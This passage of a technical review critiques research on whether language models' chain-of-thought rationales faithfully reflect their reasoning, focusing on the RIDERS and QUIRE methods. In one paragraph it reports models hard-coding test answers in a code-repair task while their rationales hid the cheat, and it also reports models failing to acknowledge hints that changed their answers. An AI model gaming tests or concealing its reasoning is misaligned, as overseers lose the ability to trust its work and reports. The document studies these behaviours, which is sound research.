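Yee, Li (a different Li) and colleagues (2024) come closer to testing recovery in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*. They put wrong numbers into correct maths rationales and let the model continue. GPT-4 recovered most often when the right number appeared earlier in the text, less often when it had to recalculate, and least often when the wrong number appeared twice. That fits the idea of recall. But having the right number to copy made more difference to recoveries in which GPT-4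 openly pointed out the mistake than to silent ones, which are more like the Gary case.

### Knowledge in the weights

A model can also fill a gap in a rationale with what it learned in training. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, argue that editing a rationale therefore can't show whether it reflects the model's own reasoning. They instead retrain some of the model's MLP weights to make one step of the rationale less likely, then ask the question again without a rationale. If doing this for at least one step changes the answer, they count the rationale as faithful.

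For Llama-3-8B on OpenbookQA, a test of elementary science, unlearning changed the answer in 44.3% of cases, while inserting mistakes into the text changed it in 18.0%. The order was reversed for Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, on StrategyQA, where unlearning changed 22.2% of answers and inserting mistakes changed 49.7%.

Tutek and colleagues treat their score as a lower bound because a model may have a second way to reach the same answer. But side effects can also inflate the score. In the OpenbookQA experiment, removing a step changed about 2.3% of answers to unrelated questions. Each rationale has around five steps, and it counts if removing any one of them changes the answer, so side effects alone could produce a rate of roughly 11%.

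The study includes only questions where the direct answer and the answer after a rationale are the same. This makes the two easier to compare, but it leaves out toxic CoT and every other case where the rationale changed the answer.

Recall from the question is a natural explanation for invented puzzles, since a model can't have learned in training that a particular Gary is quiet. It is a less complete explanation for science or commonsense questions, where the missing fact may be in the model's weights. Tutek and colleagues also use a different standard, under which a rationale can pass even if the model never reads it when answering, as long as it states knowledge that the answer depends on.

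### Measuring the direct route

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, use the distinction between the two routes to define faithfulness. A faithful rationale must be sufficient, meaning that the answer can be predicted from it, and necessary, meaning that changing it changes the answer. It must also be complete, meaning that the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the rationale is known. The Gary rationale fails the last condition if the model takes the missing premise from the question.

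One of their measures blocks attention from the answer to the prompt and records how much the answer's probabilities shift. Using it on the logic puzzles would test the recall claim more directly than ranking statements does. But it would not isolate the effect of the written words, because the hidden states at the rationale's positions already contain information from the question. "Gary is quiet" could reach the answer through those states without appearing in the text.

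Some direct influence is also harmless. If a rationale ends with 7.2% and the answer has to be a letter, the model must look back at the options to find the matching letter.

Jia and colleagues checked their measures on two reasoning models that had changed their answers after a hint. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases, and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%. A gradient measure similar in purpose to the one in *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* correctly ranked Qwen as more faithful, but the measure that blocks the answer's access to the rationale ranked them in the wrong order. This is weak validation, because a measure has an even chance of ranking two models correctly. Jia and colleagues describe the measures as diagnostics, not definitive causal tests.

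The same group tried to weaken the direct route during training. Their most consistent method lets only the rationale's tokens contribute directly to weight updates. In a code-repair task, models learned to cheat by hard-coding the answers to the visible tests. After ordinary training, their rationales almost never revealed this. Models trained with the new method still cheated, but their rationales usually revealed it.

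### Reasoning models and harder questions

Unlike the consistency test, planting hints in questions lets the experimenter know what changed an answer. Young (2026) did this in *Lie to Me* with 498 multiple-choice questions and 12 open-weight reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, the rationale acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates that differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points.

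Models are much more likely to follow what they have written when the task is hard. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in a correct rationale and had the model continue from there. Gemma-2-9B then gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials on GSM8K, 22.3% on the broad exam MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. When they changed only numbers, the rate still rose from 3.9% on GSM8K to 64.5% on harder arithmetic. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was less likely to follow the errors.

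Jia and Mu conclude that rationales are largely decorative on easy tasks. On GSM8K, this seems to contradict two other results. The consistency test found at most one mismatch in 50, and Bao and colleagues reduced accuracy to 1.8% by corrupting rationales. But Bao and colleagues changed numbers throughout the rationale and then took the answer, whereas Jia and Mu changed one step and let the model continue writing. The model could redo the calculation in the new text, so a right answer may still have depended on the rationale as a whole.

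In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how early a reasoning model settles on its answer. They trained small classifiers to predict the final answer from hidden states partway through the rationale. They also cut rationales short and made the model answer immediately. On MMLU questions, both methods predicted the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B with high accuracy from the start, well before a second model could predict them from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, prediction accuracy started near chance and rose as the reasoning went on. Using the classifiers to stop early cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar answer accuracy.

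This suggests another explanation for the Gary puzzle. The model may have worked out the answer while reading the question, before it wrote the flawed rationale, and kept it. "Gary is quiet" would then strongly influence the answer without the model recalling it at the end. Li and colleagues don't report the direct answers to the mismatched puzzles, which could separate the two explanations. If most of those answers were wrong, the model probably did recover the premise later.

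## The authors' fixes and what they test

Li, Liu and colleagues based their fixes for both problems on the idea that if written reasoning goes wrong because it lacks information from the question, restoring that information should prevent the errors. They treat the success of the fixes as evidence for their explanations. But each fix changes more than one thing, so it may work for a reason other than the one they give.

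### Residual decoding

*Focus on Your Question!* proposes RIDERS, short for residual decoding and serial-position swap, to fix toxic CoT. Residual decoding targets rationale drift while the model is writing the rationale.

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit. Greedy decoding always writes the token with the highest logit. Residual decoding takes the n tokens with the highest logits and adds a reward to each:

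new score = logit + ω × (attention to the question / attention to the whole input)

The attention weights come from layer 15, where the group had found the widest gap between correct and drifting rationales. The weight ω sets the size of the reward. The method adds the token with the highest new score to the rationale and repeats this until the rationale ends.

Suppose that in the bald eagle question "symbol" has a logit of 20 and "status" has 18. If 10% of the attention from "symbol" and 13% of the attention from "status" goes to the question, a weight of 80 adds 8 to the first logit and 10.4 to the second. "Status" then scores higher, at 28.4 to 28. The original two-logit lead made "symbol" about seven times as likely as "status", so a small difference in attention can override a clear preference.

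On Llama2-13B, residual decoding alone cut the average toxic rate across five commonsense tests from 37.1% to 22.8% and raised accuracy from 60.4% to 63.0%. This is some evidence that pushing a rationale towards the question prevents errors. It is weaker evidence that low information flow in layer 15 causes drift, because the method doesn't alter the attention weights, only which words the model writes. A rule that favoured words from the question might work just as well without using the model's internal states. The group tests neither such a rule nor the same reward taken from a different layer. It does show that more information flows from the question under residual decoding, but this is expected because the method picks tokens for their attention to the question.

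### Serial-position swap

The second part of RIDERS targets answer drift. The model writes its rationale as usual, but for the final step Li and colleagues move the question after the rationale, right before the answer. They argue that models make better use of text near the beginning or end of the input, and they support the new order with a calculation of distance.

Let the question be L_q tokens long and the rationale L_c tokens long. The key information lies μL_q tokens from the end of the question and λL_c tokens from the end of the rationale. The total distance from both pieces of key information to the answer is:

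question first: (μL_q + L_c) + λL_c

rationale first: (λL_c + L_q) + μL_q

If a 30-token question and a 60-token rationale each have their key information at the midpoint, the distances in the usual order are 75 tokens for the question and 30 for the rationale, 105 in total. After the swap they are 15 and 60, 75 in total. The change is always L_q − L_c, so the total falls whenever the question is shorter than the rationale.

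It is unclear whether the total distance matters most. ProofWriter puzzles are long. In one example from the group's later prompts, the puzzle has about 140 words and the correct rationale about 70, so the swap would increase the total distance. Yet RIDERS raised Llama2-13B's accuracy on ProofWriter from 56.8% to 78.2%, a much larger gain than on any commonsense test. The paper doesn't test the two parts of RIDERS separately on ProofWriter, so the gain may come from residual decoding. If the swap helped, the question's own distance probably matters more than the total.

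The swap also changes which part of the text can use information from the other. Normally the question comes first, so the rationale can use information from it. After the swap, the question can use information from the rationale, whose hidden states contain nothing from the question. The model may do better because it processes the question after the rationale, regardless of the distances.

A simpler change has a similar effect in models that write no rationale. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested giving models the whole prompt twice. With reasoning switched off, repetition won in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and lost in none. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help. The swap differs from repetition because its final input contains the question only once. But if presenting a question differently helps even without a rationale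 to interfere, a gain from the swap doesn't prove that the rationale had caused a loss of information.

*RecaLLM* (Whitecross and Rahimi, 2026) provides better support for the group's explanation. The researchers gave five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a long dictionary of keys and values. The prompt either named the key to look up or set a maths problem that the model had to solve to find it. All five models retrieved values much less accurately after reasoning, even though they still solved the maths. When the researchers inserted the correct key and the exact text leading up to the value, the models still often invented the value. The main failure was therefore in copying from the prompt, not in working out which key to look up.

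This fits the claim that writing a rationale weakens a model's use of its prompt. However, copying an exact value from a dictionary of at least 4,000 tokens is very different from retaining the point of a one-line commonsense question. Whitecross and Rahimi suspect that the tokens written during reasoning act as distractors, which is closer to the distraction that Yan and colleagues describe than to a loss in particular layers. As a remedy, Whitecross and Rahimi train the model to quote from its context while it reasons, and restrict each quotation to verbatim text from that context.

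### How RIDERS changes the answers

With both parts together, the average toxic rate fell from 37.1% to 13.5% and accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3%, a gain of 4.9 points over CoT. The abstract gives the accuracy gain as 5.5 points, and the text describes this as a gain over CoT, but it is the gain over direct answers, which averaged 59.8%.

The table shows how many answers each method spoiled and rescued, as shares of all questions, calculated from the paper's accuracies and toxic rates.

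| Test | Accuracy: CoT | Accuracy: RIDERS | Spoiled: CoT | Spoiled: RIDERS | Rescued: CoT | Rescued: RIDERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande | 56.7% | 60.7% | 18.7% | 6.5% | 18.3% | 10.1% |
| CSQA | 69.9% | 73.2% | 8.7% | 1.8% | 11.8% | 8.2% |
| HellaSwag | 45.4% | 50.6% | 19.0% | 6.3% | 19.1% | 11.6% |
| SIQA | 67.3% | 71.9% | 12.2% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| PIQA | 62.7% | 69.9% | 15.4% | 4.8% | 16.5% | 13.1% |

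On every test, RIDERS turns far fewer correct direct answers wrong than CoT does, but it also corrects fewer wrong ones. Part of its effect therefore comes from returning to the direct answer. This is easy to see on Winogrande, where each question has only two options, so two wrong answers must match. The CoT answer matched the direct answer on 63% of Winogrande questions, and the RIDERS answer matched it on 83%. A method that ignored the rationale completely would always give the direct answer, so its toxic rate would be zero.

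However, if RIDERS had reverted to direct answers at random, its accuracy on Winogrande would have stayed between 56.7% and 57.1%, but it reached 60.7%. Spoiled answers fell by 65% and rescued ones by only 45%, so the method was somewhat selective. A good baseline would have been a rule that chose between the direct answer and the CoT answer according to the model's confidence, because it might be selective too without returning any information from the question.

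On ProofWriter, by contrast, the drop in spoiled answers from 8.6% to 1.4% of questions accounts for only about 7 of the 21 points gained. The other 14 must come from questions that the model got wrong when answering directly. RIDERS evidently improved the reasoning itself there, which is stronger evidence that the method is useful than the drop in the toxic rate is.

### Repairs to each kind of drift

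If the two explanations are right, each part of RIDERS should mainly fix the fault it was designed for. Li and colleagues tested this on the drift cases they had counted by hand. The table shows the share of these cases that each method answered correctly.

| Cases | Residual decoding | Swap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, rationale drift | 41.9% | 58.1% | 74.2% |
| Winogrande, answer drift | 47.8% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
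| CSQA, rationale drift | 56.7% | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| CSQA, answer drift | 46.2% | 92.3% | 84.6% |

The swap repaired 58.1% of the rationale drift on Winogrande and 46.7% on CSQA, although it doesn't change the rationale. On Winogrande it repaired more than residual decoding, which the group designed to fix rationale drift. A likely reason is that the model relies less on the rationale when the question comes last and more on its direct answer, which is right in all of these cases by definition. Residual decoding also repaired nearly half of the answer drift, where the rationale was already sound.

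The paper lists CoT's own score as zero because the group selected only cases that CoT had got wrong. Random guessing would repair half of the Winogrande cases, and residual decoding did no better than that on either kind of drift. It beat chance on CSQA, where guessing among five options would repair 20%. The swap's results on answer drift are well above chance on both tests and are the paper's best match between a fix and its intended fault, though they come from only a few dozen cases.

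### Settings, other models and cost

Residual decoding has two settings, the number of candidate tokens and a weight, which the group chose separately for each test. It considered 4 candidate tokens on Winogrande and 10 on the others. The weight was 80 on Winogrande and HellaSwag, 135 on CSQA and 160 on SIQA. The group doesn't explain how it chose these values. It reports results on each dataset's development set, the part researchers normally use for tuning, and doesn't mention a separate tuning set. If the group tried different values on the same questions, the results will look better than they would on new ones. The swap has no such settings, however, and reached 63.7% by itself, slightly more than residual decoding.

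RIDERS helps other models less. With Baichuan2-13B, average accuracy rose from 59.8% with CoT to 62.8%, compared with 61.2% for direct answers. The swap alone gave 62.6%, so residual decoding added only 0.2 points. Only the swap can be applied to a closed model such as GPT-3.5, where it raised accuracy from 64.6% to 70.1% on Winogrande and from 70.6% to 72.1% on SIQA.

The method uses about 1.2 times as many tokens as CoT. Residual decoding is also slow, taking 11.9 seconds per question with three candidate tokens, compared with 4.5 for greedy decoding. The main runs used 4 or 10 candidates and probably took longer, since the method calculates attention for each one.

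### Inferential bridging and QUIRE

The swap strengthens the direct route from question to answer. *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* treats that route as the problem, because it lets a model reach the right answer without a complete rationale. Its fixes are meant to move the missing information into the rationale.

The 2024 version of the paper proposed inferential bridging. The model first answers the question, and an attribution score ranks the statements in the question by their influence on that answer. The top statements go back into the prompt as hints, and the model writes new rationales. A filter then removes the poor ones. In the Gary puzzle, "Gary is quiet" would ideally rank high, become a hint and appear in the new rationale.

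A control replaces the recalled hints with random statements from the question. On ProofWriter puzzles that need one reasoning step, Llama2-13B scored 85% with recalled hints and 89% with random ones. The group's faithfulness score was higher with recalled hints, at 87.3 compared with 83.8. Recall therefore improved the rationales by the group's standard, but accuracy didn't depend on recalling the right statements.

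The 2025 version replaced this method with QUIRE (question information recall and enhancement), which works in four steps:

1. The model produces a first answer by self-consistency, which means writing several rationales and taking the most common answer.
2. Integrated gradients pick out the three statements in the question with the most influence on that answer.
3. Each statement becomes a hint in a separate prompt, and the model writes a new rationale and answer for each.
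4. The new answers go to a vote, in which each one's weight is the information gain of its rationale, the measure of how much the question helps to predict the text.

The weighted vote can go against the majority. If one rationale with a gain of 0.9 leads to "true", and two with gains of 0.4 and 0.3 lead to "false", "true" wins by 0.9 to 0.7. Votes are weighted by gain on the reasoning that a rationale with a high gain takes more from the question and so contains fewer invented statements.

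Li and colleagues tested QUIRE with Llama3.1-8B on 500 ProofWriter questions and 400 ProntoQA questions. The last two rows show the results after they removed one of its components.

| Method | ProofWriter: accuracy | ProofWriter: faithfulness score | ProntoQA: accuracy | ProntoQA: faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | 59.2% | 55.7 | 86.8% | 78.0 |
| Self-consistency | 60.6% | 57.8 | 93.2% | 83.6 |
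| QUIRE | 63.0% | 58.0 | 95.0% | 89.2 |
| QUIRE without recall | 60.2% | 57.0 | 95.0% | 84.6 |
| QUIRE without weighted vote | 62.8% | 56.6 | 94.3% | 83.4 |

QUIRE beats self-consistency on every measure, but the accuracy gains amount to about 12 questions on ProofWriter and 7 on ProntoQA. With 500 questions and an accuracy near 62%, the standard error of a single score is already about 2.2 points. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the group gave self-consistency three rationales to match QUIRE's three, but QUIRE also runs self-consistency to get its first answer.

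With Google's Gemma2-9B, QUIRE and plain CoT both scored 65.0% on ProofWriter, while self-consistency scored only 31.0%. A majority vote over similar rationales shouldn't lower the score that much, so there may have been a problem with the sampling or with extracting the answers. On ProntoQA, QUIRE scored 92.5% with the same model, compared with 77.0% for CoT.

### What the faithfulness score measures

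The paper uses two scores for rationales. The first is BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts using numerical representations from a language model. Here it measures how closely a rationale resembles the gold rationale. The second is the faithfulness score in the table, which the group calls Faithful BERTScore. If B is the likeness to the gold rationale on a scale from 0 to 1, each question scores:

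B if the answer is right

1 − B if the answer is wrong

The final score is the average over all questions. A rationale with a likeness of 0.9 scores 0.9 if the answer is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. A rationale with a likeness of 0.2 scores 0.8 if the answer is wrong. The score is therefore high when the rationale and the answer match in quality, in line with the group's consistency test.

Like that test, neither score measures whether the rationale influenced the answer. The faithfulness score can also be high because bad rationales are followed by wrong answers. This happened in the Gemma2-9B experiment on ProofWriter, where the highest score, 58.6, went to Self-Refine, a method in which the model criticises and rewrites its own rationale. Self-Refine's accuracy was 18.5%, well below the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

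In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warned against this kind of evaluation. They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that a test of faithfulness should not use gold labels or human judgements of quality, since both reflect how people think the model ought to reason. Li and colleagues cite this paper for their definition of faithfulness but score rationales against gold ones. They also asked human evaluators to compare pairs of rationales and vote for the one closer to the gold rationale.

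Similarity to a gold rationale is still worth measuring in a logic puzzle, where it gives a fair idea of whether the proof is complete. But this measure favors recall, because the hints are statements from the puzzle and so is most of the gold proof. A model that copies its hints into the rationale will often match the gold text more closely, whether or not it uses them to reach the answer.

### Whether faithfulness raises accuracy

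The group concludes from these results that greater faithfulness leads to greater accuracy, but changes in one didn't closely match changes in the other. Compared with self-consistency, QUIRE gained 2.4 points of accuracy on ProofWriter but only 0.2 on the faithfulness score. On ProntoQA, it gained 1.8 points of accuracy and 5.6 of faithfulness. Removing recall on ProntoQA lowered faithfulness by 4.6 points but didn't lower accuracy.

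Recall seems to matter on ProofWriter, where removing it lowered accuracy by 2.8 points and faithfulness by 1.0. This is the best evidence that the method improves accuracy. It doesn't show that greater faithfulness caused the gain, because a hint containing a useful premise could improve the answer directly.

With other methods, too, a higher faithfulness score did not always come with higher accuracy. Least-to-most prompting, which splits a question into smaller ones, had a higher faithfulness score than CoT on ProofWriter (56.4 against 55.7) but lower accuracy (54.0% against 59.2%). On ProntoQA, it had a lower faithfulness score than CoT but higher accuracy.

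Even a perfect correlation would be hard to interpret, because accuracy is part of the faithfulness score. If a rationale has a likeness of 0.9 and the answer changes from wrong to right, the question's score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 without any change in the rationale. On ProntoQA, self-consistency had an accuracy of 93.2% and an average likeness of 87.5, which would give a faithfulness score of 82.4 if right and wrong answers had equally good rationales. On the same assumption, QUIRE's accuracy of 95.0% and likeness of 92.7 would give 88.4. Accuracy and average likeness would therefore raise the score by 6.0 points, slightly more than the 5.6 that the group reports, so none of the improvement came from a closer match between good rationales and right answers.

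If the explanation is right and QUIRE moves the missing premise into the rationale, the answer should depend more on the rationale and less on the question. The group could have tested the first prediction by cutting rationales short or inserting mistakes, as Lanham and colleagues do, and the second by blocking attention from the answer to the question, as Jia and colleagues do. The paper reports neither test for QUIRE.
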